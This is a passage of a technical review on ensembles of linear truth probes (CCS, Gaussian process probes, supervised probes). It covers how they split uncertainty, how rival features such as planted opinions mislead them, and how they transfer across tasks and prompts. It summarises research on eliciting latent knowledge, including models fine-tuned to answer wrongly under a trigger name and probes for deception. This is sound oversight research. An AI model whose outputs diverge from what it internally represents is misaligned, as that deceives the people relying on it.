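Suppose that ten members track the human feature and only one tracks the model's belief. On the misconception, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.13 and the disagreement term from 0.71 to 0.28 bits. With ten belief probes and one human probe, the average would be 0.87, again with 0.28 bits of disagreement. Whether the ensemble rates the claim as probably false or probably true therefore depends on how many probes track each feature.

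The copies also hide epistemic uncertainty. For the claim people know nothing about, ten human probes and one belief probe average 0.54, and their disagreement is only 0.06 bits. These figures suggest that all the probes give probabilities near 0.5, but the belief probe gives 0.95.

A researcher who trains CCS from many random starts can unintentionally get many copies of the same probe. Restarts are more likely to end at a prominent feature, roughly one along which the activations vary a lot, so a plain average of the probes gives prominent features more weight, whether or not they track truth.

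One remedy is to group the probes that give the same answer on nearly every claim and count each group once. In the example, this restores the average of 0.5 and the disagreement of 0.71 bits. But grouping only removes copies of the same candidate. Burns's 3 bits correspond to eight candidates, and if seven of those are the opinions of different groups of people who share the misconception, the average is 0.16 even with one probe per candidate. So the number of candidates matters for the ensemble as well as for Burns's plan to search through them.

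### How many truth-like features are there?

The most common objection to Burns is that the list of truth-like features would be long. Huben argued in 2022 that a language model's ability to role-play could give it many such features, according to Farquhar and colleagues, who agree. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements to the search might not exclude them.

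These characters don't have to be human either. A model might represent what a fictional superintelligence with a particular ideology would answer. That feature would give confident answers to questions no human can answer, so it would pass the 50/50 test.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss alone cannot narrow down which property a probe tracks, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero loss. Let h be such a property, coded as 1 or 0, and take a probe that returns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because one of them is 0. The probe's combined output is h. For example, a probe that tracks whether a question has an even number of letters has zero loss.

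A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Reversing a probe on some or all questions leaves the symmetric version of the loss unchanged, so one can get any set of answers at the same loss by choosing which questions to reverse.

Suppose the loss were the only evidence for choosing a probe. Every set of answers has an opposite with the same loss, so an ensemble that gave equal weight to all zero-loss probes would average 0.5 on every claim. Since each member would return 0 or 1, the disagreement term would be one bit on every claim. The members of real CCS ensembles agree much more than that, and their agreement must come from something other than the loss, such as the prompt, the optimiser or the prominence of certain features.

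The theorems show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes aren't necessarily linear. A commenter replying to Burns imagined activations in which every fact has its own coordinate, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. Any weight vector of +1s and −1s then gives opposite scores to each statement and its negation. With d facts there are 2^d such vectors, so 20 facts allow more than a million truth-like directions. Another commenter objected that a network can't compute nearly that many different things, because its parameters hold a limited amount of information.

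I think this dispute is partly about the word "feature".

Burns's hypothesis is about features that the network computes and uses, and there may well be few of those. But CCS finds directions with a low loss, and many of these may not correspond to anything the network computes. Repeating the search could therefore produce a much longer list than Burns had in mind. However, where CCS was accurate, Roger's restarts found roughly the same direction each time.

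Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report that set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, was less worried about rival features. He argued that if a model represents truth very simply, for example along a single direction, then reading it off is simpler than computing answers that merely look true, and stricter consistency checks should exclude any remaining rivals. His main question was how simply a model represents truth, which matters just as much for probes trained with labels. He thought it more likely than not that truth would stay simple to read for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the chance at 75–80%, partly because researchers could adjust the prompt or the training to make truth simple to read.

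Christiano also read the CCS results more cautiously than Burns did. CCS did about as well as the models' own answers or somewhat better, but he did not find it surprising that the activations contain a clean feature close to what the model is about to output. He thought methods without labels were mainly useful for validation. A researcher who has some labels might as well train on them, but a method that only works with labels has probably overfitted.

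### Planting a rival opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested which feature these methods find when another feature is also prominent. They trained probes on Chinchilla-70B with 50 random seeds per method, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for every method that trains without labels. Probes based on principal components or clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

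This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so its effect should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) proposes that language models also represent combinations of features. One direction might separate texts that combine "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed" from texts with the other two combinations. The two texts in a contrast pair always differ along this direction. Subtracting the mean of all the "positive" texts does not remove the difference, since half of those texts end in each word.

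One remedy is to cluster the contrast pairs by the mean of each pair's two activations, then normalise each cluster separately. In a test with random words on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression with labels.

In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserted a randomly chosen opinion of hers after each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the experiment with added words, some CCS seeds had found the word and others had not, but here the seeds did not split. An ensemble of these probes would consist mostly of copies of one wrong feature and show little disagreement. In the experiment with company texts, almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice, so an ensemble would have shown high disagreement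 on those texts. The disagreement term cannot reveal a rival feature that nearly all the members have learned.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion, rather than track her beliefs. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, needed several repetitions of her opinion before it showed a similarly clear effect. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B, and they could not reproduce the result for company texts on any of three models.

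Laurito and colleagues stress that normalising by cluster also doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They tested this on claims that include common misconceptions. CCS was 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a professor and included instructions to avoid myths, compared with 66% for a plain prompt. Clustering made almost no difference in either case. Most of the gain remained when they removed the professor and kept the instructions, so the character was not the main cause. Logistic regression trained with labels was 81% accurate under every prompt, which suggests that the information was always present and that the prompt changed how prominent it was.

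### Models with two known sets of answers

An inserted opinion only roughly approximates what a human would say. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and when asked about capitals, he picks the largest city in the region. They fine-tuned each of eight language models separately on twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Because they knew both Alice's and Bob's answers to every question, they could check which a probe followed.

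Probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly kept tracking the truth when applied to Bob's, even though the model's output there was wrong. Probes in the middle layers did this best, while some in later layers tracked the output instead. Mallen and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs scored 89%, and it still scored 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

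CCS reached 54% in that harder test. Because it needs no labels, it could also be trained on every question, including Bob's hard ones, as its inventors intended, but its score then fell to 15%. A similar method based on principal components fell from 54% to 36%. So both methods did better with a trusted selection of easy questions, even though neither used the answers. CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to Bob's answers, which is encouraging. When they did badly with Bob, they had usually done badly with Alice too.

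Mallen and colleagues also used probes from all layers together, much like an ensemble. They took the log-odds from every layer's probe for each question, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to those for Alice's easy questions, and measured how far a new question's log-odds were from it. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples from Bob. It was less reliable on the three datasets where the model had hardly learned to answer differently as Bob, so it probably depends on more than the name. The distance also depends on which layer's probe returned which value, whereas the disagreement term is the same whether the middle layers return 0.95 and the late ones 0.05 or the other way round.

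Quirky models can't test Burns's 50/50 argument, though. Bob follows a simple rule that always gives an answer, so he should never be at 0.5. His mistakes also come from brief fine-tuning, and a model may store misconceptions from its original training data differently.

### More realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues looked for features that might outcompete truth in real data. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was right. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, including some trained on labels from an easier task. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues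 think the professor's answer lowers accuracy more because it is more prominent in the activations. Normalising by cluster did not noticeably help here.

Another test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's predictions followed it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions still followed political leaning more closely, except those from the ensembles of principal components.

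One possible reason is that these ensembles can't contain ten copies of the same feature. The components' scores are uncorrelated on the training data, so if one component captures political leaning, the others must capture something else. This resembles Burns's idea of searching for one uncorrelated feature after another. Random directions all pick up some of the most prominent feature, and once their signs are aligned, those contributions add up.

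The advantage did not carry over to a dataset of online comments, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. There the ensembles of principal components, like nearly all the other methods, followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. Canavan and colleagues scored only each ensemble's combined output, so it is unknown whether disagreement among the members would have revealed the mistake.

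## Probes trained on labels of known randomness

It is hard to check whether the two terms divide the uncertainty correctly on real claims, because nobody knows how much of it is aleatoric. Researchers can make the aleatoric part known by flipping labels at random with a chosen probability. Wang, Ku and colleagues ran this test on image models in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023). They also proposed a probe that separates the two meanings of 0.5, and compared it with an ordinary ensemble of linear probes.

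They introduce the problem with an example about olives. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that only about 60% of people call an olive a fruit, and showing people more olives would not change that. If someone sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket", a made-up word, that person may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but a few more examples would settle the question.

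### How a Gaussian process probe works

An ensemble represents the plausible probes by a finite number of members. A Gaussian process probe instead keeps a probability distribution over all linear probes and updates it with labelled examples. (A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.)

For an activation vector a, let g(a) be the probability that its label is positive. A Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, describes what is known about g(a). Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β) and generally narrows as α + β grows. The prior is Beta(ε, ε), which has mean 0.5. If ε is below 1, values near 0 and 1 are the most plausible, which suits a concept with clear-cut labels. If ε is 1, all values are equally plausible, and if ε is above 1, values near 0.5 are the most plausible.

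A positive label changes the distribution at that activation from Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s), where s sets how much one observation counts. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and s = 5 in their experiments. With these values, applying the rule to one positive and one negative label gives Beta(5.1, 5.1).

| Labels seen at this activation | Distribution of g(a) | Mean | Expected-entropy term (bits) | Disagreement term (bits) |
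| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| One positive | Beta(5.1, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| One positive, one negative | Beta(5.1, 5.1) | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The mean is 0.5 both before any labels and after two contradictory labels, but the uncertainty shifts from mostly disagreement among the possible classifiers to mostly entropy within each classifier.

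These figures are for exact Beta distributions. To link different activations, Wang and colleagues write a Beta variable as a ratio of Gamma variables and approximate the logarithms of the Gamma variables with normal variables f_α and f_β. They then give f_α and f_β each a Gaussian process. The probability is g = sigmoid(f_α − f_β), so f_α − f_β is the logit. The approximation is rough for a prior as extreme as Beta(0.1, 0.1), but the paper describes an adjusted parameter that improves it.

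A label also affects the predictions for similar activations. The size of the effect depends on the kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Wang and colleagues add a constant coordinate to each activation for the bias, then use a constant times the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. With this kernel, every function drawn from the distribution is linear in the normalised activation. The posterior has an exact formula, so there is no need to train hundreds of ensemble members.

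With one rabbit photo as a positive example, a probe on the image model CoCa gave another rabbit photo a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to 0.6, because CoCa's activations for rabbits and dogs are similar.

### Judged probability, alea and episteme

The probe has three outputs. The judged probability is the mean of g(a) and corresponds to an ensemble's averaged output. Alea is the expected-entropy term, measured in nats (natural logarithm) instead of bits. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a fair coin has an alea of 0.69.

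Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a). It is high when this distribution is concentrated, so a high value means more knowledge, whereas a high disagreement term means less. The two differ in more than sign, because the disagreement term measures how much a label would reduce the entropy of g(a) on average.

Suppose that g(a) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Its episteme is −ln 0.02, or 3.9, and the disagreement term is practically zero. If the same total width is split into two bands, one from 0 to 0.01 and the other from 0.99 to 1, episteme is still 3.9, but disagreement is 0.96 bits. Episteme depends on the total width of the bands, however far apart they are.

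Wang and colleagues report these results for the olives:

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The result for "fruit" is close to the human figure of 60%, with high episteme and an alea near the maximum. For "blicket", episteme is much lower, as it should be for a new concept, but the judged probability is 91% rather than 60%. Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to return a probability near 0 or 1 with low episteme, and this result comes fairly close to that. The low alea does not show that "blicket" is a clear-cut concept, because with ε below 1 the prior already assumes that it is.

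The disagreement term, calculated from the judged probability and alea, is about 0.08 bits for "fruit" and 0.12 bits for "blicket", so it hardly separates the two. At a judged probability of 91%, total uncertainty is only 0.44 bits, which limits how large the disagreement can be. The episteme values are best used only for ranking. Any distribution between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.91 has a negative entropy of at least 1.4 nats, so the reported 0.49 must be on some other scale.

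### The test with flipped labels

3D Shapes is a dataset of computer-generated images, each showing one object in a room. The images differ in the colours of the floor, wall and object, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on these images and probed its activations for colour concepts, such as whether the floor has a warm or a cool colour. They randomly changed some positive labels to negative, so that a truly positive image kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They never changed negative labels.

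The baseline was a linear ensemble of 100 logistic probes, each trained on a bootstrap resample of the labelled images. When the true label probability was 0.5, the correct alea for a positive image was 0.69. The linear ensemble's alea was far too low with more than two labelled images, and its averaged outputs were extreme with eight or more. Its episteme should increase with the number of labelled images, but it was higher with two than with more.

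As the Gaussian process probe's episteme rose, its judged probabilities gathered around the correct value of 0.5 and its alea rose towards 0.69. When no labels were flipped, alea fell towards zero. With few labels, alea could be low in both cases, so a low value is informative only once episteme is high. Across all numbers of labelled images, the judged probabilities correlated more strongly with the true label probabilities than the ensemble's averages did.

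At a true probability of 0.5, about half of the ensemble's averaged outputs for positive images were between 0.8 and 1, and the other half were between 0 and 0.2. An average can only be that extreme if most members agree. Total uncertainty is 0.72 bits at an average of 0.8, and lower at more extreme averages. The correct total is 1 bit, so at least 0.28 bits of aleatoric uncertainty was missing. Averaged over all the positive images, however, the outputs were close to the true probability.

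The Gaussian process probe's better probabilities did not make it more accurate. At a true label probability of 0.25, it mostly gave positive images a probability below 0.5, which is correct as a forecast of the noisy label but counts as misclassifying the image. Its accuracy was therefore about 50%, lower than the ensemble's, although it still ranked positive images above negative ones almost perfectly.

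### Why coin flips make linear probes confident

A linear probe can fit random labels perfectly when there are few labels and many dimensions. In the setting of *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), some direction separates the training data as long as there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per dimension. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 3,584 coordinates per activation, that would be about 8,600 labelled claims. Once the data are separated, scaling up the weights always lowers the logistic loss, so only the regularisation penalty or early stopping keeps the outputs away from 0 and 1. Although the logistic loss is a proper scoring rule, it then rewards confidence much as the loss in contrast-consistent search does, because the probe has fitted the noise.

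Real activations vary very little along many of their dimensions. A probe needs very large weights to use these dimensions, and even a light penalty discourages such weights. But collecting more examples than the threshold does not immediately remove the problem. According to *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), the calibration error of unregularised logistic regression is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, even when the true relationship is logistic.

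A small case shows how this affects the two terms. Take 20 claims whose activations have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly are. Coin flips decide the labels. A probe without a bias can fit any set of labels by putting positive weight along the activations of the claims labelled "true" and negative weight along the others. Suppose training minimises the sum of the logistic losses, in nats, plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Because the activations are at right angles, each claim is a separate problem. If p is the probability the trained probe gives to the label it saw, and z is the corresponding logit, then

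λz = 1 − p

A small λ requires a large z. If each member of a large ensemble is trained on new coin flips, each claim is labeled "true" for about half the members and "false" for the other half, so the averaged output is 0.5 and total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Penalty λ | Members' outputs | Expected-entropy term (bits) | Disagreement term (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
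| 0.017 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.14 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The correct division is 1 bit of expected entropy and no disagreement, since the labels are pure noise. With a light penalty, nearly all of the noise appears as disagreement.

Bootstrap resamples produce a different error, because they all draw on the same set of labels. About 63% of the resamples contain a given claim. If the claim's one coin flip came up "true", probes trained on those resamples return 0.95 at λ = 0.017 (slightly more if the claim was drawn twice). The other probes have no weight along the claim's activation and return 0.5. The average is 0.78, with 0.55 bits of expected entropy and 0.20 bits of disagreement. No probe returns 0.05, because none was trained on the label "false" for this claim. The total uncertainty is therefore about a quarter of a bit too low,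 and more resamples would not correct this. The shortfall is similar in the 3D Shapes results, where the 100 probes also shared one set of noisy labels.

Other kinds of models also underestimate noise when labels are few. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained several kinds of ensembles and Bayesian networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. The expected-entropy term should have stayed constant because the noise in the data did not change, but in models trained from scratch it usually rose as data was added. When they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained image network, disagreement was very small and the expected-entropy term fell as data was added. A linear probe on frozen activations matches neither case exactly, since its weights are trained from scratch but its inputs come from a pretrained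 model.

### What regularisation and temperature do to each term

As the penalty gets stronger down the table, uncertainty moves from the disagreement term to the expected-entropy term, which is an improvement for coin flips. Temperature scaling has the same effect without retraining. It divides each member's logit by a constant T, so T = 2.1 turns outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.8 and 0.2, and T = 7.3 turns them into 0.6 and 0.4. In general, a penalty can also change the direction of w, while a temperature changes only the size of the logits. Applying the temperature to the averaged output instead would have no effect on these claims, because their average is 0.5, which has a logit of 0.

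The drawback is that both methods also reduce real disagreement between probes. When probes for truth return 0.95 and probes for popular belief return 0.05, T = 7.3 cuts the disagreement term from 0.71 to 0.03 bits, so a question that one trusted label would do much to settle now looks like noise. Similarly, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that too much regularisation in deep ensembles usually leads to overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

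Researchers usually choose the penalty for other reasons. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains its probes on a language model's hidden states with a fairly strong penalty because many dimensions may be irrelevant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a penalty of λ = 10 to reproduce an earlier deception probe. Both choices are sensible for accuracy, but they also largely determine how an ensemble of such probes would divide its uncertainty. Part of the gap between the Gaussian process probe and the linear ensemble may also come from how strongly the linear probes were regularised.

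Heiss and colleagues propose two constants in place of one temperature. If fₘ is a member's logit and f̄ is the mean logit, the adjusted logit is

((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ) / c₁

Here c₁ is a temperature, and c₂ scales the members' distances from their mean. If all members return 0.95, changing c₂ has no effect, but raising c₁ makes them less confident. If they are split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05, f̄ is zero and only the ratio c₂/c₁ matters, so it is impossible to tell from such claims which constant is wrong. Finding out also requires claims on which the members favor the same answer with different confidence.

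The method picks the pair of constants that minimizes the averaged output's logarithmic loss on a labelled calibration set. On six text classification tasks with fine-tuned language models, it lowered that loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. When the training data grew from 10% to 100%, the epistemic estimate of the 50-member ensembles fell substantially on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. Heiss and colleagues note that their calibration sets were rather large. This is a problem for truth probes because trusted labels are scarce.

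### From images to claims

The results on flipped labels are from 2023 and come from image models, with artificial noise that was independent from image to image. Human labels for claims contain random slips, which resemble this noise, but also shared misconceptions. A Gaussian process probe trained on such labels would predict the misconceptions with high episteme and low alea, because it measures uncertainty about its training labels.

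No published work appears to have tested a Gaussian process probe, or any other Bayesian distribution over truth classifiers, on a language model's activations for true and false claims. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) comes closest. They fitted Bayesian linear models that predict each layer's activations from the layer before, separately for questions that the language model had answered correctly and incorrectly. They then used the likelihoods under these models in a regression to predict whether an answer was correct. On Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions, this regression had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for Qwen3-8B's own top probability. But a regression on the raw activations also reached 0.829, so the Bayesian step added almost nothing there. The distribution is over maps from one layer to the next, so it does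 not provide a judged probability, alea and episteme for a claim.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies Gaussian processes to embeddings of 20 sampled answers from a vision-language model. *Does It Know?* adds a third class, "uncertain", to contrast-consistent search, but this class does not separate noisy labels from missing ones.

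Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers put distributions over small adapters because a posterior over billions of parameters is impractical, but a linear probe has only a few thousand weights. The kernel may need more care because activations in language models often share a large common component. This would make the cosine similarity between the activations for almost any two claims close to 1, so a label on one claim would shift the predictions for all the others. Subtracting the mean activation first would probably help.

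## Probes trained on different tasks and prompts

Labelled claims are easy to collect for some kinds of question, such as which country a city is in, and hard to collect for others. A researcher may therefore train one probe on each available task and average them, hoping that their mistakes cancel out. When this ensemble is applied to a new claim, most of its probes will have been trained on other tasks. If they disagree, the claim may be hard, the probes may track different features (which can also happen when they are trained on a single dataset), or some of the probes may contain no information about this kind of claim. The disagreement term doesn't distinguish between these cases.

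### How well probes transfer between tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained seven probes to predict whether a language model's own answers were correct. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on each other's data, while probes for biology and for maths problems mostly worked only on their own data. The pattern was similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh worked clearly worse than training on the seventh task itself. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small networks and a learned rule for choosing between them, did no better.

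Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026). They discarded the answers estimated to be most uncertain first and measured how quickly the quality of the remaining answers rose, on a scale where 1 is the best possible order and 0 is a random one. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small neural network probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a mixture that left that dataset out, and 0.35 when trained only on other tasks. The language model's probability for its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57.

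A probe on the top layer did only slightly worse when tested on the task it was trained on, scoring 0.54, but its score fell to −0.14 when it was trained on other tasks. New probes trained on each kind of data still did well, so the information was still present. Stacey and colleagues conclude that its relationship to the activations changes from one dataset to another.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on simple true and false statements and applied them to exam questions and trivia. On the exam questions, these probes generally ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than probes trained on exam questions did. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe rated above 0.5 raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. This filter kept 80% of the answers, which implies that it kept about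 93% of the right ones but also 65% of the wrong ones.

### Why a probe can be confident outside its own task

A linear probe computes w·h + b for any activation h, and nothing in this formula measures whether the training data contained anything similar. Let μ be the mean activation on a new task. The logit then splits into two parts:

w·h + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(h − μ)

The first part is the same for every claim in the new task. Azizian and colleagues found that activations form separate clusters for different tasks, so μ can be far from the mean of the training data, which can make the first part large. If the first part is 2.94, a typical claim gets a probability of 0.95 even if truth has no effect on the logit.

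The second part varies between claims, but possibly for reasons unrelated to truth, such as text length. If this part is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 and the first part is zero, about a third of the claims get a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. The output depends on how far the activation lies along w, regardless of the cause. This overconfidence differs from the kind caused by too few labels, because it can affect a probe that is perfectly calibrated on its own task.

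Subtracting the new task's mean activation requires no labels and removes most of the first problem, but none of the second. It also centres the logits on the probe's bias b, which is usually near zero if the probe was trained on balanced data. The probe then classifies roughly half the claims as false, even if nearly all of them are true.

Refitting the probe on bootstrap resamples may not reveal the problem either. With a large training set, the refits have nearly the same w, so they share the same offset and all return about 0.95. The disagreement term is then close to zero for claims the probe has no information about.

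There is less published evidence on how confident probes are outside their own task than on how well they rank answers. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, the probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and only 52% of right ones. The 80th percentile of the acceptance rate for wrong answers was 69%, so on some tasks a probe accepted most of them. Stricter thresholds lowered the average for wrong answers to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of right answers. These figures count outputs above a threshold, so they do not show how extreme the probabilities were.

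Bao and colleagues found that on some datasets, adding examples to the prompt improved the ranking but worsened the calibration, and they suspect overconfidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), by contrast, probes on language models that grade other models' answers were slightly underconfident on easier datasets. An unfamiliar task can apparently make probes either overconfident or underconfident.

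### Many confident members with no information

Suppose that each member of an ensemble returns either 0.95 or 0.05 for a claim, with equal chance, independently of whether the claim is true and of the other members' outputs. As the number of members grows, the average approaches 0.5 and the disagreement term approaches 0.71 bits. The closer the members' outputs are to 0 and 1, the closer this limit is to the maximum of 1 bit. No member is a serious candidate for a truth probe, but a conventional reading of the disagreement term would be that the ensemble contains strong rival hypotheses and that more data would settle which is right.

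We can now add one probe that is always right, returning 0.95 for true claims and 0.05 for false ones. A coin flip decides ties in the table.

| Uninformative members alongside one that is always right | Accuracy of the average | Mean disagreement term (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 62% | 0.65 |
| 99 | 54% | 0.71 |

Nine uninformative members are enough to make an ensemble unreliable, even if it also contains a perfect probe. The disagreement column would be the same for ensembles of the same size in which no member was right more than half the time. Disagreement depends only on how the members' answers split, and a reliable probe differs from members that guess at random as often as another random guesser would.

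Here the disagreement term overstates how much we learn from trusted labels about which member to believe, because it equals the information gained only if one of the members describes how the labels arise. With ten labels and 1,000 uninformative members, about one member will match every label by luck. Bayes' rule then gives that member about 60% of the total weight, even though it has only a 50% chance of being right about the next claim.

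A better check is to compare the members on easy claims from the new task, because uninformative members disagree on those too. Pairwise agreement, which helps identify reversed copies, is less reliable here. A probe with a large offset gives the same answer to almost every claim in the task, so two such probes can disagree almost every time without either being a reversed copy. These probes are easy to spot by looking at each one's outputs separately.

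The nine uninformative members need less weight in the average, and making them less confident isn't a substitute. If all nine returned 0.5, they would pull the average toward 0.5 and hide the good probe's answer, just as the copies of an unsure human probe hid the belief probe's.

Stacey and colleagues tried something similar with a single probe but did not test ensembles. They combined the probe with the language model's own answer probability, relying more on the answer probability the farther an example was from the training data. With short answers and training data from other tasks, the combination scored 0.57, the same as the answer probability alone, so it had in effect stopped using the probe.

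### Orthogonal probes can agree

The angle between two probes' weight vectors is only a rough guide to whether the probes agree. Azizian and colleagues describe cosine similarities below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, although two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Across pairs of tasks, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred. They interpret this as showing that the geometry causes the transfer failures, but the correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained and does not establish a cause.

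Roger's replication of CCS, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gives a clear counterexample to the shortcut. He trained a probe, then a second with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. For probes trained on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, a language model trained to answer questions, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

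Roger took this as evidence of many truth-like features. He estimated that choosing among them would require at least 20 bits of information, since combinations of good directions are often good too. Burns replied that he cared about how many of these directions behave differently. If all 20 directions sort the claims into roughly the same two groups, they are equivalent for his purposes.

Roger did not measure how often the two probes agreed, but their accuracies set a minimum. One probe is wrong on 8% of the claims and the other on 9%, so they agree on at least 83%, and on 99% if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. An ensemble of these orthogonal probes would therefore show little disagreement on most of the test claims. This minimum doesn't apply to unfamiliar claims, where the probes' accuracies are unknown.

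A commenter on Roger's post explained how this can happen. Suppose every coordinate of the activation contains the same truth signal plus a little independent noise. One probe reads only the first coordinate and another reads only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, but if the noise has 1% of the signal's variance, their logits have a correlation of 0.99.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a measure that takes this into account, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

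cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' logits on the test data, and the square roots are the logits' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the logits. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes ranked claims from other domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of what the ordinary cosine compares hardly affects the outputs. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same strong relationship in eight conditions that covered different models, layers and concepts.

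For an ensemble, this correlation is easy to compute and requires no labels, but it is unaffected by offsets and scale. Two probes whose logits have a correlation of 1 can still return 0.95 and 0.05 for the same claim if their biases are far enough apart, and the full difference is included in the disagreement term.

### Changing the prompt

Ensemble members can also differ in the prompt around the claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks ranging from single facts to counting cities in a list and arithmetic.

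For single facts, their negations and pairs of facts, the probes for the two prompts had low cosine similarity and became almost orthogonal. Probes for differently worded instructions were much more alike, so the presence of an instruction seems to matter more than its wording. When probes trained on bare statements were applied to activations from the question prompt, their ranking got much worse, at some layers for single facts and negations and consistently for counting. The decline was smaller for arithmetic probes.

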